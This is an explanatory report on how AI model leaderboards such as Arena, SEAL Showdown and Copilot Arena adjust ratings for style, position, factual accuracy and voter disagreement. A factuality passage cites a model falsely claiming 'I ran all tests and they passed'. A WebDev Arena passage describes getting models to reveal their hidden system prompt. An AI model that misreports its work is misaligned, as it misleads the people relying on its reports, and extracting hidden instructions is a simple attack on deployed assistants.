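Very negative answers also beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena thinks this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where a model that holds back fails to do what the user asked. Tone is part of the task in such battles, so correcting for it would remove some of the credit for doing the task well.

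### When length is part of the answer

The same difficulty applies to length. Some of the extra lines in the forty-line script might stop two photographs taken on the same day from getting the same name. A visitor who votes for the script for that reason is rewarding better code, but the vote still raises the length coefficient. Style control then takes points away from models that write long answers, including points they earned for better code.

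LMSYS acknowledged when it launched the correction that its analysis is observational. It looks for patterns in votes on the answers models happened to write, so something else could make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step.

Whether extra length is useful seems to depend on the task. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often prefer longer answers because they contain more detail and supporting evidence. Some users also explicitly ask for long answers. However, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared people's choices between clinical answers with separate safety grades. The winning answers were systematically longer, but the models people preferred tended to score worse on the safety-critical measures.

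A coefficient in these corrections doesn't prove that a feature causes voters to prefer an answer, and loading time is the clearest example. The data company Scale AI runs a rival ranking, SEAL Showdown, which corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that voters favored answers that loaded more slowly. People presumably don't enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

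Slow models may often spend the extra time reasoning, which can improve their answers. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If the thinking had improved its answers, the correction penalized the model for that improvement.

One of the better arguments for correcting style is that it can remove a handicap that comes partly from how a model was connected. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers when Scale AI used them through their programming interface. Scale AI showed voters the raw output, though another app might have laid out the same content neatly. Both models ranked low, and correcting for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

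To argue for correcting ratings for style, LMSYS imagines one model that gives correct but terse answers and another that gives weaker answers in long, well-formatted prose. A single uncorrected rating can put the second model ahead, and readers can't tell why. Publishing a style-corrected rating alongside it lets them see how much style matters and choose the ranking that suits their purpose. The correction also makes padding a less reliable way for developers to raise a model's rank.

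This is a good argument for showing both rankings, but a weaker one for treating the corrected ranking as a measure of substance, because the fit removes only the effects of the features it includes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, claims only that its controlled model accounts for "measured presentation differences". *RSI Arena* uses the original four features and leaves out tone, so a confident manner or a script full of reassuring comments would still count toward a model's rating, apart from any effect of the added length.

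A platform could measure how formatting affects votes by showing the same words to randomly chosen voters either with or without headings and bold text. The effect of length is harder to isolate, because cutting an answer usually removes content too. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomized trials of length and formatting, but the tone analysis eight months later was still observational.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare machine-written answers, some with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is stronger evidence that presentation can outweigh accuracy than a correlation in arena votes would be. But it doesn't show that the judges valued length for its own sake, since an answer that is too short may leave out something they wanted.

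### Why Search went back to ordinary ratings

On August 26, 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its Search leaderboard, which ranks models that search the web. Arena had noticed that style affected search votes differently from ordinary chat votes, though it did not specify how. It returned to the basic Bradley–Terry fit while it studied the difference.

Voters seem to like long search answers. *Search Arena* (2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.334, compared with 0.249 for chat in 2024, although the two analyses may have scaled length differently. Even if the coefficient is larger for search, the correction can still be used, because it can be estimated from search votes. The bigger problems are that the four features ignore citations and that a long answer may reflect better research.

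*Search Arena* offers some support for the second possibility. A version of the search model sonar-pro that could draw on more web material won 63.9% of its battles, compared with 57.6% for a version with a medium allowance. If the extra material also made its answers longer, a length correction would remove some of the rating it gained by finding that material. The same comparison for GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

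### The left-hand answer and the familiar company

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from direct chats that it turns into battles. After voting, the visitor returns to the direct chat (Arena, 2026). Arena found two further biases in these votes. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns.

Arena added a term for each bias in the text, vision, search and document rankings:

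log-odds that A wins = strength gap + style terms + δ × direct battle + κ × company match

"Direct battle" is 1 if the vote came from a converted chat and 0 otherwise. Model A is always on the left, so δ acts as a bonus for the left-hand answer in those battles. If two models were equally strong and the left-hand one won 52 of 100 such battles, δ would be 0.08, or about 14 rating points. Arena doesn't say how it codes the company match, but a natural choice would be 1 if only A comes from the same company as the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise.

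If the site randomly chooses which model goes on the left, the left-hand bias helps each model about as often as it hurts, so correcting for it should make little difference to the ranking. The company bias would not cancel out this way. If half of all direct chats were with one company's models, those models would benefit from the bias far more often than their rivals.

Random placement also makes δ easier to interpret than a style coefficient. The left-hand model is no better on average than the right-hand one, so any excess of votes for the left must come from position. The company effect is harder to interpret because the visitor chose the earlier model. A programmer may be talking to a Claude model because Claude handles that kind of code well, in which case another Claude model might also give the better answer. Correcting for company would remove that advantage along with any preference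 for a familiar style.

An earlier dataset contained hints of the same effect. In 2025, when a visitor kept chatting after a vote, Arena gave the winning answer to both of the next two models as context. Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in the first, but their results fell less when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. Arena found no consistent pattern for OpenAI's models.

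SEAL Showdown has a similar problem in every battle, because one of the two answers always comes from the model the user was already talking to. Scale AI includes a term for that model and a constant that can account for a preference for one side, even in the ratings it publishes without style control.

### Checking the claims themselves

On July 14, 2026, Arena introduced an optional adjustment for factual accuracy in its Text and Search rankings. In its announcement, Arena argues that rewarding style is fine, since communicating well is part of a good answer, and that the deeper worry is a polished answer that hides mistakes. Arena had come to see style control as an indirect remedy for this, and the new adjustment checks for mistakes directly.

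Arena takes a random sample of battles and breaks each answer into separate claims. It keeps only claims that a web search could settle, such as a statement about a default setting in the programming library PyTorch, and drops opinions such as "The current president is doing a good job." AI search agents estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates against a set of verified examples. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.

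An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are correct and beats one whose claims are false. If neither answer makes checkable claims, only the human vote counts.

The computer then looks for a single set of ratings that fits both kinds of result as well as possible, by minimizing

(1 − w) × misfit to human votes + w × misfit to factual results

The weight w is 25%. Suppose A wins 60% of the human votes against B but only 40% of the factual comparisons. If the two models met only each other, the combined fit would give A a win rate of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, and its lead would shrink from 70 points to 35. A would fall behind only if it won fewer than 20% of the factual comparisons. If it had won just 51% of the human votes, it would fall behind if it won fewer than 47% of the factual comparisons. Factual accuracy can therefore easily reorder models that voters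 rate almost equally, as they do at the top of the leaderboard.

For the launch, Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. About 87% of the claims in text answers and 89% in search answers were true. When Arena gave more weight to accuracy, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, and most open-source models also fell. Across all models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between human preference and factual accuracy, so readers can learn little from votes alone about which models get their facts right.

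Arena does not recommend ranking on accuracy alone. Because the comparison uses averages, an answer with nine true claims and one false one loses to an answer with a single true claim. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and notes that a model could avoid all errors by never claiming anything. Arena considers the 25% weight enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still respecting what people prefer.

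The adjustment has a narrower use for code. It can catch a false statement about how a library works, though Arena found models reasonably accurate on software topics. If a model says "I ran all tests and they passed" when it ran nothing, Arena treats the statement as a hallucination outside the scope of the factual check, because no website can confirm or refute it. The adjustment also does not run the code, so a renaming script that overwrites half the photographs could pass if the explanation around it were accurate.

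## When voters disagree

Even after these corrections, each model gets a single rating, which assumes that all voters share one ranking and that their votes depart from it only at random. Suppose 100 people each compare models A and B once, and 60 choose A. Each person might choose A about 60% of the time, or 60 people might always prefer A and 40 always prefer B. The ratings are the same in both cases, but in the second, the higher-rated model is the wrong one for 40 people.

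### How consistent voters can produce a cycle

Suppose three equally large groups vote on three models, and every voter is perfectly consistent.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B two to one. B also beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This is a preference cycle, and no ranking can match it because whichever model comes first loses to one of the others.

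If each pair meets equally often, every model wins half its battles. The Bradley–Terry fit matches each model's total wins, so it rates all three models equal and predicts even odds in every pair, although the actual votes in each pair split 67 to 33. Every voter has a clear favorite, but the ratings are tied just as they would be if voters had flipped coins.

In a cycle, adding a copy of one model can also reorder the others. Suppose B's developer enters a second version that performs identically. A now has two opponents it usually beats, and C has two it usually loses to. When the ratings are refitted, A moves about 29 points above the two Bs and C drops 29 points below them, though voters' preferences haven't changed. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) include this sensitivity to copies among their objections to Bradley–Terry in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. Near-copies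 are common on Arena, where the September top ten included two settings each of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### Differences by task, language and profession

Rankings differ by task. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by the topic of the prompt and compared each topic's ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for questions about servers and storage, but 0.70 for the visible part of websites and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics.

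These figures show that models have different strengths, not that people disagree about the same task. Khalaf and colleagues looked for disagreement between languages in 37,109 votes on 23 models from the same public dataset. English-language voters favored Claude Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Chinese, Polish and Russian voters favored Gemini. Two randomly drawn votes on this pair would come from languages with opposite majorities 47% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. For the five most divided pairs, the figure was between 42% and 47%.

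These percentages come from very small samples. The Opus–Gemini comparison has 54 English, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese votes. Even if two models were equally good in all four languages, English voters would prefer one model and the other three groups would all prefer the other about one time in eight. Since 23 models make 253 pairs, chance alone could easily produce five such cases.

The evidence on profession is stronger. Scale AI knows the job titles of the contributors who vote in its SEAL Showdown ranking, and Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, used them to sort 108,176 battle prompts into 12 professions. They tested whether letting models' strengths vary by profession fit the votes better. The extra flexibility would raise their test statistic to about 209 by chance, but it reached 393, or 305 after they accounted for the topic of the prompt.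 Profession therefore seems to matter beyond topic, although the statistic doesn't show by how much. It may also overstate the certainty if a few contributors cast many of the votes.

In 32,535 battles about code, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 entries higher than other people did. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of code each group judged, not only taste. Gu and colleagues also found that engineers ask more about infrastructure and security, while other people ask more about AI models and spreadsheets.

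Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles, although the two replies were often nearly the same.

### How much of a personal ranking is noise

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted a separate ranking for each of the 115 people who had voted in at least 25 battles in an early Chatbot Arena dataset of 13,383 users. The average correlation between a personal ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04, or almost none, with Bradley–Terry. They conclude that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for choosing a model.

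Much of this gap is probably noise. These users entered an average of 59 prompts each and the ratings covered 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a person's battles. A rating based on six votes would have a margin of error of about 280 points either way, even if the opponents' ratings were known exactly. The personal rankings would therefore look very different from the overall one even if all 115 people had identical tastes.

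The difference between the two methods also suggests noise. Elo, as used here, moves a rating by at most 32 points per vote, which limits the effect of a lucky win. Bradley–Terry has no such limit, and a model that has won all its battles has no finite best-fitting rating. Gârbacea and colleagues instead interpret the difference as a sign that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. One could test this by splitting each person's votes into two random halves and ranking the models from each half. If the two rankings differed from each other as much as from the overall ranking, there would be little evidence of personal taste.

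The better evidence for personal taste is that it was partly predictable, which pure noise would not be. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each person's ratings from the topics and writing style of that person's prompts. Their predictions had 35% less error than the average ratings did for Elo, and 12% less for Bradley–Terry. However, they tested the predictor on only 18 people and chose its design by its results on the same 18, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

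Few visitors will cast enough votes for a personal ranking, so Gârbacea and colleagues suggest inferring a new user's topics and style from a few prompts and recommending the models that similar users preferred.

### A set of winners in place of a ranking

Khalaf and colleagues start from the maximal lottery, a method from voting theory that doesn't assume a shared order. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of models, calculate the share of votes that each one won, ignoring all other pairs.
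2. Find a probability for each model such that a model drawn with these probabilities would win at least half the time, on average, against any opponent.
3. Report the models with a probability above zero as the top tier.

Such probabilities always exist. If one model beats every other, it gets 100%. In the three-model cycle, each model gets a third. Against A, for example, the draw produces A itself (which counts as half a win), B (which beats A a third of the time) or C (which beats A two thirds of the time), for an average of one half. If a copy of B enters, the two Bs share B's third, and A and C keep a third each.

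The method's weakness is that a small change in who votes can greatly change the result. Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which English voters prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish voters agree except that they prefer C to A, also by 80% to 20%. If 51% of the voters are English, A narrowly beats C and the lottery always picks A. If 49% are English, C narrowly beats A, which creates a cycle, and the lottery picks A and C about 49.5% of the time each.

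Their remedy, the robust lottery, uses the probabilities that give the best worst-case result across voter groups and opponents. The analyst decides how far the mix of groups might shift. On the Arena votes, the ordinary lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all the probability, while the robust lottery, with full protection for all four languages, spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

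The robust version also did better for the worst-served language, and modestly worse for the best-served, on votes that Khalaf and colleagues had held back for testing. That supports the idea that some language differences are real. But the robust version also reduced the drop in win rate between the votes used in the calculation and the held-back ones from about 6% to 2%, so part of the gain may come from not relying entirely on one model with a lucky record.

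A lottery gives readers a shortlist with probabilities, but not the order of the models outside it. Someone also has to choose the groups. A lottery needs many more votes than Bradley–Terry, which estimates one number per model, because it requires a win share for every pair. Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 had about 100 votes for each possible pair, if spread evenly. That leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on each win share, before any split by language. Khalaf and colleagues dropped 30 of the 53 models in the dataset to have enough votes per pair.

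In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) look for a separate set of winners for each prompt, task or user group. Most pairs of models have never been compared in a given context, so a program has to predict the missing results, and its errors can change which models win. The researchers' method reduces this problem by adjusting the predictions according to how far they differ from the votes people cast.

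### Making room for a large minority

Pairwise totals can completely hide a serious disagreement. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical population in which 60% of people rank six models from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A, so each model beats every later one by 60% to 40%. It then describes a second population with the same result in every pair, but in which everyone's favorite is A, B or C.

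A top three of A, B and C suits everyone in the second population, but in the first it gives 40% of people the three models they like least. Bradley–Terry and the ordinary maximal lottery cannot distinguish the two populations because they use only the pairwise totals, which don't show which votes came from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues want a ranking to pass a test called local stability at every cutoff. A top-three list passes if no more than a third of people prefer the same excluded model to everything on the list. For a top five, the limit is a fifth. In the first population, the top three are A, B and C, but 40% of people prefer F to all three of them, so the list fails.

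Their method first chooses a small group of models that represents many people well. It sets those people aside, chooses a smaller group of models for the people who remain, and repeats this until the list is full. To get a ranking, it builds lists of one, two, four, eight and more models and adds the new models from each list in turn. Models added from the same list are in arbitrary order, so the platform could show them as tied.

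Haghtalab and colleagues tried this out on voters simulated from Arena data on 20 models. They treated each of 20 prompt categories as a cluster of voters whose tastes resembled that category's ranking, and varied how much voters differed within a cluster. The Bradley–Terry top five failed the test at two of the three levels of variation and the top four at one, while the new method always passed. The simulation matters because the mathematical guarantee allows about 16 times the limit for a single list, so it rules out nothing for a list of 16 models or fewer.

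Real voters may not form such clusters, since the same programmer may ask for both code and recipes. The method also has to choose each pair based on earlier answers, and it needs many comparisons from each person, roughly in proportion to the number of models being ranked. In the January 2024 data, the average Chatbot Arena user had cast fewer than three votes.

### Separate rankings for tasks and occupations

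Arena partly addresses disagreement among voters by publishing separate rankings for different kinds of prompts. On November 5, 2025, it added rankings for eight occupational fields, including software and IT, law and government, and medicine. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* presents them as a way to tell "generalists", models that adapt to any field, from "specialists", which excel in one.

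On the same day, Arena introduced Arena Expert, a ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that show the deepest and most specific reasoning. An older category, Hard, includes about a third of prompts. Using fewer prompts widens the margins of error. The table applies these shares to two models from the September leaderboard.

| Ranking | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 27,189 votes, ± 5 | 2,906 votes, ± 11 |
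| Hard (about 33%) | about 9,060 votes, ± 9 | about 970 votes, ± 19 |
| Expert (5.5%) | about 1,500 votes, ± 21 | about 160 votes, ± 47 |

Arena says expert prompts separate models more sharply, which would offset some of this loss. But the gaps between the leading models would have to grow a great deal to be detectable with a margin of 21.

These categories classify prompts rather than voters, so a student's vote on a contract question counts toward the legal ranking just as a lawyer's does. Arena's help page describes expert prompts as the work of "expert contributors", but according to the changelog, Arena selects them by their content. Each category also has a single ranking, so the coding ranking still averages software engineers' votes with everyone else's.

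Jung and colleagues propose letting readers build their own ranking from the existing votes. In their prototype, a user selects topics, gives each a weight and sees how the order changes. Someone choosing a model for a school tutoring service could remove software development and give more weight to science and history. However, a narrow selection has the same wide margins of error as any other small category. When Jung and colleagues divided the prompts into more topics, the chance that two models' intervals overlapped rose almost in step with the number of topics.

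### Who the voters are

Arena's users come from 150 countries, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, but they are not a representative sample of those countries or of AI users. About 30% of the prompts in the 2025 dataset were about software or AI, which suggests that developers are heavily overrepresented. Of the votes Khalaf and colleagues used, 71% came from English prompts and 13% from Polish ones. Almost twice as many votes came from Polish prompts as from Chinese ones, although Chinese has many times more speakers.

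Voters are anonymous, and the public data doesn't include their age, occupation or skill level, so Khalaf and colleagues had to group them by the language of their prompts. HUMAINE, another collection of pairwise votes, records age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation, so researchers can study group differences more directly.

Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", whose choices it considers arbitrary. This should remove some noise, but people with consistent and unusual tastes might also look anomalous, and Arena doesn't explain in its announcement how it distinguishes such people from arbitrary voters. Companies also can't use the public votes to find out what experienced programmers prefer, because the data doesn't identify them.

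## How people compare code

The meaning of a vote on code depends on what the voter can see. In a chat arena, the visitor who asked for a photo-renaming script gets two blocks of text and may run them or only read them. Other platforms bring the comparison closer to how people use code. Copilot Arena puts two suggestions into a programmer's own file. WebDev Arena and its successor, Code Arena, let voters open and try two web apps. BigCodeArena runs two programs and shows what each does.

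### Two suggestions in one file

Copilot Arena, also published as EvalX, is a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Like the commercial product GitHub Copilot, it suggests code as a programmer types, displayed as "ghost text" that isn't part of the file until the programmer accepts it. Copilot Arena shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other, instead of GitHub Copilot's one at a time. Pressing Tab accepts the top suggestion and Shift+Tab the bottom one. A programmer who likes neither keeps typing. The extension counts each acceptance as a vote and then reveals which models wrote the two suggestions.

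Programmers vote here as they work, and they have a reason to care about the vote because the chosen code goes into a real project. They also know that project, while the models have access only to the current file. But they may accept a suggestion only because it is close enough to fix by hand. If both suggestions are useless and they keep typing, no vote is recorded, so the ranking doesn't reflect the failure.

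*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from 10 models in three months. Its 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, or about one for every 390 suggestions and seven per person. They found the extension through open-source communities or the VS Code store, and had to turn off any other completion tool to use it. The ranking therefore reflects a small, self-selected group and the rare occasions when its members accepted a suggestion.

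### Keeping the wait short

The longer a suggestion takes to appear, the less likely a programmer is to accept it. Copilot Arena waits until both suggestions are ready, so the slower model sets the delay. If one model needs 0.8 seconds and the other needs 2, the user waits 2 seconds. To shorten the wait, Chi and colleagues estimated the delay for each pair of models from past requests and drew pairs with the probability

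p(i, j) = exp(θ_ij / τ) / (sum of exp(θ / τ) over all pairs)

Each pair has its own θ, which a computer adjusts to reduce the expected wait, so fast pairs are drawn more often. The constant τ limits this effect, and larger values bring the pairs' chances of being drawn closer to equal. With τ between 5 and 10, the median wait fell by a third, from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

The drawback is that faster pairs of models appear more often than slower ones. Unlike Chatbot Arena, Copilot Arena weights all votes equally in its published fit, so the uneven pairing can distort its ratings. Every model received at least 2,000 votes, so even the slow models have enough data.

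Showing both suggestions at once also prevents voters from favoring the faster model. This makes the comparison of the code fairer, but it leaves out speed, which programmers care about in daily use. When Chi and colleagues added speed and length to the fit, longer suggestions tended to win and slower models did slightly worse. The interval for speed reached zero, so its effect may be due to chance. Voters couldn't tell which model was slower, so impatience with it can't explain the effect.

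### Getting chat models to fill a gap

Programmers often add code in the middle of a file. In the renaming script, the cursor might sit between the line that reads a photograph's date and the line that saves the new name. A good suggestion has to fit the code before and after the cursor. This task is called "fill-in-the-middle". Developers train some coding models to do this, but train most chat models to write from beginning to end. When Chi and colleagues asked chat models to fill gaps, the models mostly understood the task but repeated neighboring code or got the formatting wrong.

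Their solution lets the model write a more natural snippet that starts with a little of the code before the gap and ends with a little of the code after it. The extension then cuts out the repeated parts. Chi and colleagues tested this on 1,640 programs with a random piece missing. With the same basic prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from filling 56.1% of the gaps correctly to 73.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 7.4% to 49%. The method helped in 93% of the combinations of model and prompt. The exceptions were Gemini models. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 62.0% to 56.1% with the basic prompt.

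Users were therefore judging each model together with the platform's way of asking it for code. Llama 3.1 70B would presumably have ranked much lower with the original prompt, despite having the same programming ability. As a check, Chi and colleagues ran DeepSeek Coder both with its built-in gap-filling and with their workaround. The two versions received nearly equal ratings, but the second had so few votes that a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

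### Most voters took the top suggestion

Users accepted the top suggestion 86% of the time. The extension orders the models' suggestions at random, so this habit doesn't favor any model, but it makes good and bad models look more alike.

Suppose some voters always take the top suggestion, and the rest compare the two and choose top and bottom equally often. To reach 86%, the first group must cast 72% of the votes, which leaves 28% from people who compared. A model that wins 70% of real comparisons would then win only about 56% of all votes:

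0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 70% = 55.6%

Its lead would shrink from 147 rating points to 39, and the platform would need more than ten times as many votes to establish which model was better.

Real voters took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion and nine to accept the bottom one. Chi and colleagues conclude from the six seconds that pressing Tab was not automatic, but six seconds is also enough time to read the top suggestion and accept it without studying the other. The timing of bottom choices fits this explanation. When the two suggestions were similar, people took longer to accept the bottom one, as they would if they were looking for differences, but not the top one.

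### How the ranking compares with others

DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the Copilot Arena ranking, with Codestral, a coding model, close behind. GPT-4o mini came last. Chi and colleagues found that this order had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding category and 0.48 with its overall ranking, but between −0.15 and 0.10 with three fixed coding tests (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench). Smaller models tended to do better on the fixed tests than with programmers.

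Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that human feedback captures something the fixed tests miss. They may be right, but ten models are too few to establish it. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and even the strongest correlation here falls slightly short.

The coding tasks in Copilot Arena differed from those in Chatbot Arena and many fixed tests. Copilot Arena's users wrote in 103 programming languages, and half of their files had more than about 1,600 characters of surrounding code. In Chatbot Arena, only 40% of coding prompts included any code, and 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap in the code. Algorithm problems, the staple of many fixed tests, made up 18% of Copilot Arena's data.

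To see which differences matter, Chi and colleagues split the votes in four ways and looked for pairs of models whose win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points.

| Votes compared | Pairs with a large change, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Website and server code against algorithm problems | 14 |
| Longest fifth of contexts against shortest fifth | 8 |
| Filling a gap against continuing from the end | 7 |
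| Other programming languages against Python | 3 |

The kind of task changed the results far more than the programming language did. For example, against four of its nine opponents, Llama 3.1 405B did worse on website and server code than on algorithm problems. Chi and colleagues suggest that some models have seen too many competition-style problems in training, and that skill in one programming language carries over to others.

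Sample size may explain part of the contrast. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 258, of which about 46 would concern algorithm problems. A win rate from 46 votes has a margin of error of 14 points. Votes could also be sorted by task only when users shared their code, whereas the extension recorded the file type for everyone. Chance probably produced more of the 14 changes than of the 3, but is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

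### Web apps that voters can open

Visitors to WebDev Arena described a website or app and saw two working versions side by side. They didn't need to read code, so people who couldn't program could vote too. The site also showed apps with errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*. Voters can notice a blank page or a button that doesn't work much more easily than a mistake in a page of code.

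The site's hidden instructions limited what the models could build. Willison, in *WebDev Arena*, describes starting a request with "No React" and asking for a small tool in plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the basic languages of web pages. Both models still used React, a popular library for building interfaces. Willison then asked for a page that displayed the hidden instructions, and both models produced the same text, which told them to act as expert React engineers and to use TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and Tailwind, a styling toolkit. The ranking therefore measured skill with those tools more than web development in general. A vote for either model in Willison's battle would have counted as a win, even though both had ignored the request.

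Another problem was that many votes came from the sample prompts on the site's main screen. Arena removed the duplicates, which cut the total from 103,096 votes to 61,473, and recalculated the ranking. Only a few models changed places, including DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o.

Voters on WebDev Arena also picked a winner more often than chat voters. Ties of either kind made up 26% of the votes, compared with 35% in Chatbot Arena, and a much larger share of them were "both are bad". This fits the idea that opening an app exposes failures. It could also mean that building a web app is harder than answering a typical chat question, so both models fail more often.

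### From one-shot pages to agents

On November 12, 2025, Code Arena replaced WebDev Arena as the source of the web development ranking. Models now work as agents that plan the app, create and edit files, run commands and revise their work over many steps. Visitors watch the models build the app and try it in a live preview. They can also look at the source files and ask for changes before voting.

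LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* names three criteria for judging the result when a visitor asks for, say, a text editor with a dark mode.

- Functionality is whether the app does its job, such as saving and formatting text.
- Usability is whether it is clear and responsive, so that the visitor can find the dark mode switch without hunting for it.
- Fidelity is whether it matches the request. An excellent editor without a dark mode would fall short.

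The same announcement also lists design, taste and aesthetics among the things voters assess. The more attractive of two apps may work less well, such as a text editor that loses the user's text. Each voter decides whether looks or function matters more, so a reader can't tell whether a model ranks high because its apps work or because they look good.

LMArena started the Code Arena ranking from zero because the new system differed from WebDev Arena in scoring, environment and assumptions. It kept the WebDev Arena ranking online for a time as a historical record. A model that wrote a React page in one attempt on WebDev Arena could test and repair its work on Code Arena. Merging the votes would have combined results from these two different tasks into one rating, while models that had appeared only on Code Arena would have been rated on the newer task alone.

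The new ranking grew from 95,449 votes on 34 models on January 9, 2026 (LMArena, *WebDev Leaderboard*, 2026) to 391,241 votes on 90 models on June 19, when Claude Fable 5 led with a rating of 1,654 (Arena, 2026). Its leading models were also much further apart than those on the text leaderboard. In January, 115 points separated first place from ninth, so the leader would be expected to win 66 of 100 battles against the ninth-placed model. On the text leaderboard in early September, the gap between first and ninth was 14 points, or 52 expected wins in 100. Voters may find it easier to tell two apps apart than two chat answers, but the text leaderboard also has many more models competing for the top places.

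Code Arena's ratings also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a working environment. In March 2026, Arena added three OpenAI entries labeled "codex-harness", such as "gpt-5.4-high (codex-harness)". Readers can see from the label that these entries use Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, instead of Arena's harness. But if one of them beats a rival that runs in Arena's harness, readers can't tell from the votes how much of the win is due to the model and how much to Codex.

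### The web rankings of 2026

During 2026, Arena divided web development into several rankings.

| Ranking | Start | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | February 26 | Pages that fit in a single document |
| React | February 26 | Apps with several files that have to work together |
| Image-to-WebDev | April 15 | Web pages built from an image |
| Seven prompt categories | May 8 | Web development votes sorted by type of request |
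| Full-stack | July 28 | Apps with databases, logins and outside services |

Through October 26, 2026, Arena's changelog listed no separate ranking for 3D work. A 3D browser game would presumably count toward the gaming category.

The split between HTML and React separates small jobs from larger ones. A React app has to divide its interface into components, handle navigation between pages and keep information consistent across files. Voters see only some of this work. Two apps can look and behave the same even if one has tidy components and the other repeats the same code in five places, which would make it harder to change later.

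Arena created the seven categories by grouping more than 250,000 prompts from five months according to what users wanted. One prompt can belong to several categories. The most common, with about 29% of prompts, is "reference-based design", where the user asks for something that resembles a known product, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows. The others are informational websites, data and analytics apps, consumer apps, games, simulations (about 15%), and tools for creating or editing content. Over time, the share of games and simulations has fallen as business-like requests such as company websites and dashboards have become more common. This shift could lower the overall ranking of a model that excels at games, even if the model performs as well as before.

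Models have different strengths across these categories. In Arena's comparison, GPT-5.5 High stood out in games and simulations, and Meta's Muse Spark stood out in company websites, reference-based design and consumer apps. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended thinking ranked high in all seven categories.

How much a voter can check depends on the request. One of Arena's sample prompts asks for a chess game that highlights legal moves and detects checkmate. A few clicks show whether the pieces move and the board looks right. To test checkmate detection, a voter has to play both models' games until someone wins, and few visitors are likely to do that before voting. A company website has fewer hidden rules, so a quick look reveals more of what matters.

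This problem is greater for full-stack apps, which have both a visible part in the browser and a server that stores data. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates support for these apps to July 2, almost four weeks before the ranking. Arena's examples are a members-only shop and a learning app that remembers a student's progress over days or weeks. The models can run any command in the system's command line, search the web and set up a database, and users can put the finished app online. According to Arena's help page *How to Build Web Apps in Code Arena* (2026), users get these features by making clear in the prompt that they want a full-stack app.

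A voter would need at least two accounts to test the members-only shop carefully. The database may have "row-level security", rules for which records each user can read. If the model got these rules wrong, one customer could see another's orders, but a voter with a single account wouldn't notice. Someone who votes minutes after the learning app is finished also can't know whether it will still have the student's progress next week.

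### Programs that voters can run

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea beyond web pages. It builds on Chatbot Arena and adds a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs each model's code. It supports ten languages, including Python, Java, C++ and Rust, and eight environments for things such as web pages, games and diagrams. Voters see two anonymous answers and what each program produced, such as a chart, an error message or a playable game. They can also use the programs, edit the code and run it again.

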